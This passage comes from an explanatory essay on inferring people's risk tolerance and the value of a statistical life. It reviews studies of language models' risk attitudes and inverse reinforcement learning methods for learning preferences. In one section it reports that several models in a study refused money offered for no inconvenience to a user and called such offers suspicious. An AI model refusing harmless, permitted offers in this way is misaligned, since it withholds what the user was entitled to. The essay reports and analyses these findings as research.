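| Instruction to the model | Mistral-7B before training | After training on all three kinds of example |
|---|---|---|
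| Be risk-loving | 7.23 | 3.92 |
| Be risk-neutral | 4.32 | 3.43 |
| Be risk-averse | 3.56 | 3.61 |

The trained model gave nearly the same answer whatever the instruction, and when told to be risk-averse, it was no more cautious than before training. It may have become worse at following the instruction rather than acquired a lasting dislike of risk. A version trained only on harmless answers still responded strongly to the instruction. When told to love risk in the $10 task, it bet $9.00, compared with $8.16 for the original model.

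Either way, the experiment shows that a little training on one subject can change a model's choices in another. The people who wrote the training examples may have endorsed refusing to help with a bomb, but they expressed no view about how much to invest in shares. A model's own choices are therefore poor evidence of society's risk tolerance.

### A risk setting inside a model

Researchers can also change a model's choices without retraining it. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, make 3,000 choices between gambles that could pay $0, $50 or $100. They used these choices to estimate how strongly the model favoured each possible gamble. They then identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that tracked these estimates, and added or subtracted it while the model ran.

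Adding the pattern made the model choose risky gambles more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Patterns found in the same way also changed its ratings of 150 everyday risks, such as bungee jumping and cheating in an exam. The model described stealing a cable television connection as a relatively minor offence when the pattern was added, and as unethical when it was subtracted.

So Gemma represents something about risk that applies beyond gambling. But the change affected both how dangerous the model rated things and how willing it was to take a chance. These are the two things an observer of human behaviour most needs to tell apart. Zhu and colleagues found that adjusting choices worked best late in the model's processing and adjusting ratings worked best much earlier, which suggests that the two are at least partly separate.

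Neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory described the overall pattern of Gemma's choices. Fitting either theory could still produce a number for the model's risk aversion, but that number would summarise its choices badly. The experiment tested whether researchers can control a risk attitude. It did not test whether Gemma had learned the right one, because it compared the model with theories of human choice rather than with actual people.

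### Predicting other people's gambles

To find out what models know about people, researchers have to ask the models to predict human choices. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with surveys of 1,307 people in four cities. They gave two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-mini, each person's age, gender, education, income and city, and asked the models to choose between lotteries as that person would. They then estimated r, the measure of risk aversion described earlier, where 0 means risk neutral and higher values mean more caution.

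| City | People surveyed | r from people's choices | r from GPT-4o's predictions | r from o1-mini's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o portrayed people as more cautious than they were everywhere, and o1-mini did so everywhere except Hong Kong. The errors are large in practice. One gamble in the Sydney survey pays either 20 or 0.5, with equal probability. For someone with the r estimated from people's choices, it is worth as much as a guaranteed 7.3. With GPT-4o's r it is worth only 1.7, and with o1-mini's it is worth 5.6.

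GPT-4o put the four cities in the right order, from Hong Kong as the most cautious to Nanjing as the least. This doesn't establish that the model knows about local attitudes, because the order could also come from differences between the surveys' lotteries. The Hong Kong prizes, for instance, were 100 times the Sydney ones in face value, and the Dhaka and Nanjing surveys used a different format. The Dhaka respondents were also all taxi drivers, so they are a poor guide to the city.

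Asking in Chinese made the predictions worse in both Hong Kong and Nanjing, although Chinese is closer to the language those participants normally use. For Nanjing, GPT-4o's r rose from 0.36 to 0.95. The people were the same, so a government that used the model to estimate public caution would get a different estimate if it translated the question.

These comparisons test only aggregate forecasts, so a model could match a city's average r while getting many individuals wrong. The lotteries also involve no danger, so even perfect predictions would not show that a model can estimate what people would pay to avoid a risk of death.

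The study doesn't establish why the predictions were too cautious. A model's own attitude to risk may influence its predictions about others, and Ouyang and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They gave versions of Mistral-7B transcripts of large American companies' earnings calls and asked how each company planned to change its investment spending. On a scale from −1 for a substantial decrease to 1 for a substantial increase, the original model's forecasts averaged 0.124. After the model was trained on all three kinds of ethical example, its forecasts averaged 0.001 and no longer had a statistically significant relationship with what the companies went on to spend.

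The question was about the companies' plans, so the model's own risk preferences should not have affected its answers. However, a score of zero could mean either that the model predicted no change or that it found no relevant information in the text. The extra training may have made the model less likely to guess, which would move the average towards zero without the model classifying the companies as cautious.

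### Choosing on a user's behalf

An assistant that books travel or manages appointments has to trade money against a particular user's time and comfort, so it needs to know more than what people usually do. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) offered six models money in return for some inconvenience to an imaginary user and recorded whether the models accepted. They varied the sum from €0.10 to €1,000 and defined a model's price for the inconvenience as the sum it accepted half the time.

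| Model | Wait 60 minutes | Walk 5 km | Wait 60 minutes more for food | Electric shock at 50% of pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | Under €0.10 | Over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

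This comes closer than the lottery studies to measuring the kind of trade-off in a VSL, with discomfort in place of danger. The models clearly differed in that trade-off, as Claude's price for an hour of waiting was 55 times Gemini's. In the earlier speed model, if two drivers differed only in the value they put on time, and by that same factor, one would drive 2.2 times as fast as the other.

The prices also changed with details that should hardly matter. GPT-4o's price for the hour fell from €5.32 to €2.49 when the user asked for help in the first person. Llama's rose from under €1 to over €1,000 when the question was in Chinese. Most of the models sometimes turned down money for no inconvenience, even €1,000 for waiting zero minutes, and some said such an offer was suspicious. People are wary of free money too, so the models may have learned to refuse it from human writing. Asking the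 models to reason before they answered greatly reduced these refusals but did not make their prices more alike.

These were models from 2024, and later ones may give more consistent prices, but those prices could still be wrong. Cedro and colleagues did not ask people what they would accept for the same inconveniences, so their results can't show whether Gemini's prices were too low or Claude's too high.

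People may not want an assistant to take every risk that they would take themselves, so even complete data on how people weigh risks would not show what they want from an assistant. In Cooper and colleagues' experiment, participants were more cautious when choosing for society than for themselves. If users expect similar caution from a machine that acts for them, an assistant that copied their choices perfectly would take more risk than they want.

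## What further information would narrow the answer?

More records of the same kind would do little to show whether a driver fears crashes, dislikes speeding or misjudges the odds. Other kinds could rule out some of these explanations, though each requires its own assumptions.

### The same people in different conditions

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider two people who share a reward function and follow maximum-entropy choice, but face different dangers or discount the future differently. If the conditions differ enough, the two records together determine the reward up to a constant. The ordinary and icy roads discussed earlier show how this works. Let b be everything a driver gets from a fast trip apart from the risk of a crash, and D the cost of a crash, both in minutes. A driver with β = 1 who goes fast on 73% of ordinary trips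 and 0.7% of icy ones has

ordinary road: b − D × (1 in a million) = 1

icy road: b − D × (4 in a million) = −5

Subtracting one from the other gives D = 2 million and b = 3. A driver who merely disliked speeding would go fast equally often on both roads, so D would be zero.

A third road provides a test. If it is twice as dangerous as the ordinary road, this driver should go fast on 27% of trips. If the driver actually went fast on 60%, no values of b and D would fit all three roads. Under the theorem, either one reward function fits (up to a constant) or none does. So varied conditions can also show that a record contains no stable rate.

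Cao and colleagues tried the method on a simulated world with ten states and five actions. Given one person's behaviour, their program reproduced it almost perfectly but learned the wrong reward. When they added the behaviour of a second person, who had the same reward but cared much less about the future, the program recovered the reward from all six random starting points, apart from a constant and small numerical errors.

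The program had the exact choice probabilities, the level of noise and the consequences of every action. Cao and colleagues warn that with real data, conditions that are too similar can magnify small errors. If the second road were only 10% more dangerous than the first, an error of 0.1 in the measured difference between the roads would change D by 50%. On the icy road, the same error would change D by less than 2%.

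*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that both records can come from one person if conditions change while the reward stays the same, as may happen when a new safety device or law arrives. It also notes that real people do not follow the idealised model. Rawat and Rust cite a proof, also from 2022, that sufficiently varied conditions can allow correct predictions under new conditions even when part of the reward remains unknown. Such predictions may be enough to decide about a new road.

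### Measuring beliefs separately

The calculation for the two roads assumes that drivers know how dangerous ice is. If they think it only doubles the risk, the same behaviour implies a D of 6 million.

One response is to infer beliefs along with preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a program that does this in a simple simulated world and compares its inferences with those of human judges. Several explanations often fitted the same few actions, and the judges also gave several. The program could reproduce their range of explanations, which helps describe the ambiguity but does not remove it.

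Asking people how large they believe a risk is adds a new measurement. The answers will be rough, because few people can put a number on a risk of 1 in a million. If reported beliefs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, a value of a statistical life (VSL) estimated at $10 million could be from $3.3 million to $30 million.

To check the answers experimentally, researchers could tell a random half of a group of drivers the true risk, ask everyone again what they believe, and record their speeds for several months. If the informed drivers came to believe the risk was higher and slowed down, their earlier speed partly reflected an underestimate of the risk. If they came to believe this but did not slow down, the danger probably mattered less to them than the analyst had assumed. Researchers would need to ask about beliefs again because drivers who did not believe what they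 were told might also keep driving at the same speed.

### Questions that separate the candidates

An analyst who can ask questions doesn't have to wait for informative situations to occur. In the earlier example, a risk-neutral driver and one who averages the worst tenth of outcomes behaved identically whenever the chance of a collision was 10% or less. Asking whether they would accept a 150-minute detour to avoid a 25% chance of a collision would tell them apart, because the risk-neutral driver would accept up to 250 minutes and the other only 100.

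*Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) describes a program that automates this choice of question. The program starts with a list of possible risk attitudes. After each answer, it lowers the probability of any attitude under which that answer would have been a serious mistake. In one version, it then picks the question on which the two most probable attitudes differ most.

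There is a proof that, under certain conditions, for any two candidate attitudes to risk, some question can tell them apart. One condition is that there are at least three possible outcomes. If the only outcomes are life and death, everyone prefers the lower chance of death, whatever their attitude to risk, so the question must include a third outcome, such as an injury or a delay.

In simulations with 36 candidate attitudes, the program needed up to 5,000 rounds of random questions to identify the right one, and far fewer rounds when the questions were chosen. When the true attitude was missing from the list, the program eventually settled on the nearest candidate. That may be harmless if the candidates are closely spaced enough, but the program would not indicate that the person's attitude was of a different kind.

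The simulated people never made mistakes. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) extends the approach to people who sometimes answer against their own preferences. Liu, Liu and Wei prove that their method finds the right candidate, with an error that shrinks roughly exponentially as the number of questions grows.

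How noisy people's answers are still matters a great deal. Suppose two possible risk attitudes would lead to different answers on every question. If people answer in line with their true attitude 80% of the time, each answer changes the odds between the two attitudes by a factor of four, and it takes about 4 questions on average to reach odds of 20 to 1. At 60%, it takes about 37 questions, more than most people would have the patience to answer.

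Random mistakes are also the easier kind to handle. Someone may reliably choose the safer bet but reliably put a higher price on the riskier one. A program that asked only for choices would produce a confident estimate of that person's attitude to risk, with no sign that their prices imply the opposite.

### Decisions with no obvious answer

Some existing records are far more informative than others. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, take the example of an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating someone who is not having one, and 1 − c the cost of missing one. A doctor who minimises the expected cost treats whenever

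probability of a heart attack ≥ c

If the doctor starts treating at a probability of 2%, the doctor must consider a missed heart attack 49 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Patients who are certainly having a heart attack, or certainly not, reveal nothing about this ratio, because every sensible doctor makes the same decision about them. Similarly, we learn little from a pedestrian who waits for a passing lorry or crosses an empty street. We learn much more from the smallest gap in traffic the pedestrian will accept.

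The number of decisions needed to find the threshold is at most

ln(2/δ) ÷ (p × ε)

where ε is the desired precision, δ is the chance of missing it and p measures how many cases fall near the threshold. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, finding c to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes 369 decisions. If a tenth as many cases fall near the threshold, it takes about 3,700. Even then, a threshold between 1% and 3% means that a missed heart attack is between 99 and 32 times as bad, so rare dangers require much finer precision.

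The method still works when doctors make some kinds of mistakes. If a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, an analyst who knows this can still recover c. If the analyst doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, recovering c requires further conditions and many more decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove these claims but did not test them on real doctors. They also assume that the analyst knows the true probabilities and that the doctor minimises expected loss. If doctors start treating at a true probability of 2% but believe it is 4%, the analyst will infer a ratio of 49 when the ratio behind their decisions is 24.

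In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a program learned both the average reward and how much rewards varied. From ten runs by a simulated risk-averse agent, it located two prizes and detected that one was uncertain. But the researchers had built risk aversion into the model, so the result is weak evidence that a program could discover a person's attitude to risk unaided.

### What people have left in place

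People also leave evidence in their surroundings. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that enters a room where someone called Alice has been walking around for some time. A vase in the middle of the room is still intact, so she has probably been avoiding it. The paper's program simulates what Alice might have done under different reward functions and favours those under which she would have left the room as the robot found it.

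In small simulated worlds, the robot avoided breaking a vase and a toy train. It also picked apples without being told to, because it saw apples in a basket, and it changed the train's battery. It failed when the vase was far from Alice's route. She would never have had a chance to break it, so the intact vase was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. The robot did better when it did not know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase.

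A society's surroundings could provide similar evidence about danger. A guard rail on a mountain bend suggests that someone thought the drop worth guarding against. A missing rail is harder to interpret, because the road may be little used or the council may have had no money. The program also needs an estimate of how long people have had to act. When Shah and colleagues assumed that Alice had spent much longer in the orchard than she had, the program inferred that she cared little about apples, since she could have picked more. An old building without sprinklers could mislead the program in the same way if the owners had only recently learned of the fire risk.

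The researchers gave the program a complete account of how its world worked and a list of the features that might matter, but nobody has such an account of a city. The idea also shares the weakness of Starr's argument about accident records, because people's surroundings reflect their mistakes as well as their preferences. Asbestos in the walls of a school is not evidence that parents accept asbestos. The method also misses preferences that nature satisfies. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen, which people need but did not put in the air.

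### Track records and one general question

In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) doubt that choices among lotteries are a good way to learn a user's risk attitude. They instead recommend using records of what the user has done in similar situations and the user's own account of how willing they are to take risks in general.

The argument rests on evidence that lottery choices are a poor measure of risk tolerance. In one experiment, people were more cautious when the winnings were real than when they were imaginary. Different lottery methods also rank the same people differently. By contrast, in a survey of 22,000 Germans, a simple question about willingness to take risks measured people's general attitudes to risk fairly reliably. A trading record has a further advantage for an investment assistant because it contains the same kind of decisions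 the assistant will make.

Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore propose asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and assigning them to one of five classes. A travel assistant would get the most cautious users to the airport six hours before an international flight and the boldest one hour before. It could then adjust to each user's behaviour, without applying what it learned about flights to health or money. They predict that a few preset classes may work better than learning each person's attitude individually, because a detailed model fitted to unreliable answers would mostly fit the noise. Developers could also exclude reckless attitudes from the preset classes.

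There are good reasons not to rely on this scheme. People forget, and they may describe themselves as they would like to be. In the German survey, risk attitudes in different areas of life correlated at about 0.5, so a person's attitude to risk in driving would account for only about a quarter of the variation in attitudes to health risks. The general question also predicted choices in experiments with real money, which suggests that paid lotteries measure part of the same trait and that the main problem may be with hypothetical lotteries.

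A more serious problem for inferring a society's risk tolerance is that a score of 7 does not specify how much someone would give up to reduce a risk. Someone has to decide that it means arriving two hours early, which supplies the trade-off the system was meant to learn. A user may also arrive early partly to enjoy the airport shops. Clatterbuck and colleagues have not tested the scheme, and they acknowledge that some users may be happier with an assistant whose attitude to risk differs from their own. The classes seem a sensible starting point for a travel assistant, but a government could not use them to decide how much to spend on crash barriers.

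### Acting on a range

Even with better information, the estimate may still have to be a range. As with the airport residents' two figures, a range is enough to decide the easy cases, where the cost falls outside it. If the evidence supports a value of a statistical life anywhere from $2 million to $50 million, a measure that costs $1 million per death averted passes a cost-benefit test and one that costs $60 million fails.

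A measure that costs $8 million per death averted is harder to judge. For example, crash barriers might cost $80 million a year and avert ten deaths a year. At a VSL of $2 million, their costs would exceed their benefits by $60 million a year, but at a VSL of $50 million, their benefits would exceed their costs by $420 million a year.

One way to decide is to average over the range, which requires a probability for each value.

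| Probabilities | Average VSL ($ million) | Yearly net benefit of the barriers ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Every value from $2 million to $50 million equally likely | 26 | +180 |
| Each doubling of the VSL equally likely | 14.9 | +69 |
| 95% chance of $2 million, 5% chance of $50 million | 4.4 | −36 |

The first two rows both describe someone who claims to have no idea where in the range the true value lies, yet their averages differ by $11 million. The evidence that produced the range may not favour either row.

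Choosing the option with the least bad worst case requires no probabilities, but with the same facts, the choice can depend on how the analyst counts losses. If the analyst compares building with doing nothing, the worst result of building is a net loss of $60 million, so the cautious choice is not to build. If the analyst instead adds up all losses, including deaths, doing nothing could cost $500 million a year and building costs $80 million whatever the value of a statistical life, so the cautious choice is to build.

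A third rule minimises regret, the gap between the chosen option and the one that would have been best. The largest possible regret is $60 million from building and $420 million from not building, so this rule leads to building the barriers under either way of counting. Any measure that costs less than $26 million per death averted, the midpoint of the range, would pass. The rule's weakness is that it depends only on the ends of the range, so an analyst who raised the upper end to $200 million because of one odd study would raise the cut-off to $101 million.

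Averaging uses more of the evidence and seems the better rule when there is some basis for the probabilities. But its errors don't even out over many decisions the way luck does. If the true value of a statistical life is $3 million and the system uses $14.9 million, it will overspend on barriers, filters and fire alarms.

That makes it worth asking before settling on a figure. If the VSL is equally likely to fall in each doubling of the range, a perfect answer about the barriers alone would be worth about $16 million a year on average, because it would prevent the system from building them when the VSL was below $8 million. The system only needs to learn whether the VSL is above or below that threshold, so in a region of a million people it could ask whether residents would each pay $80 a year to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. If the law gives the decision to a transport department,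 the system should give the department the range and the reasons for it, and let the department choose.

Asking takes time, and a year's delay would mean ten more deaths if the barriers work as expected. If a measure is easy to reverse, such as a lower speed limit, a government could introduce it at once and ask while it is in force.

### Deliberation and published standards

Public deliberation can provide reasoned judgements about which risks are acceptable, which no record of behaviour contains. In a citizens' jury, for example, members drawn by lot hear evidence and question experts before they answer. A jury could consider whether the residents near an airport are entitled to their present safety, which determines whether their $100 or their $300 is the relevant figure. It could also speak for children, who bear traffic risks without choosing them, and consider technologies that nobody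 has used yet.

Juries can fail in similar ways to surveys. The organisers choose the experts and the options, confident members may sway the rest, and nobody has to pay for the safety the jury recommends. Members who have never thought about a risk of 1 in 100,000 may also base their answers on the first price they hear. Running several juries with different organisers and opening prices would show how much these problems affect the results. If the juries' answers ranged from $3 million to $40 million, deliberation would have done little to narrow the range.

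A published standard is easier to apply because everyone can know in advance which trade-off an institution will use. An institution using the US Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million would approve the barriers. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that people do not usually expect a lawyer or financial adviser to share their attitude to risk, and rely on openness and explicit rules instead.

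Standards can also be used to check behaviour. Laidlaw and Russell suggest comparing emergency medicine guidelines on the trade-off between errors with the trade-off that doctors actually make. If a guideline implied treating at a 2% chance of a heart attack and doctors waited until 5%, the doctors would be counting a missed heart attack as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, instead of 49 times. The doctors might be careless, or the guideline might ignore crowded wards, and an observer would have to ask the doctors to find out.

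Some standards are poor evidence of what the public would accept. A law may forbid an agency to consider costs, as in the vinyl chloride case, and a new government may change the accounting, as happened at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 2026. Many drivers ignore some limits but support enforcing them. A standard may also repeat evidence that the AI system already has. The EPA based its value of a statistical life (VSL) on older published studies, so a system that used both the official figure and those studies would count the same evidence twice and become overconfident.
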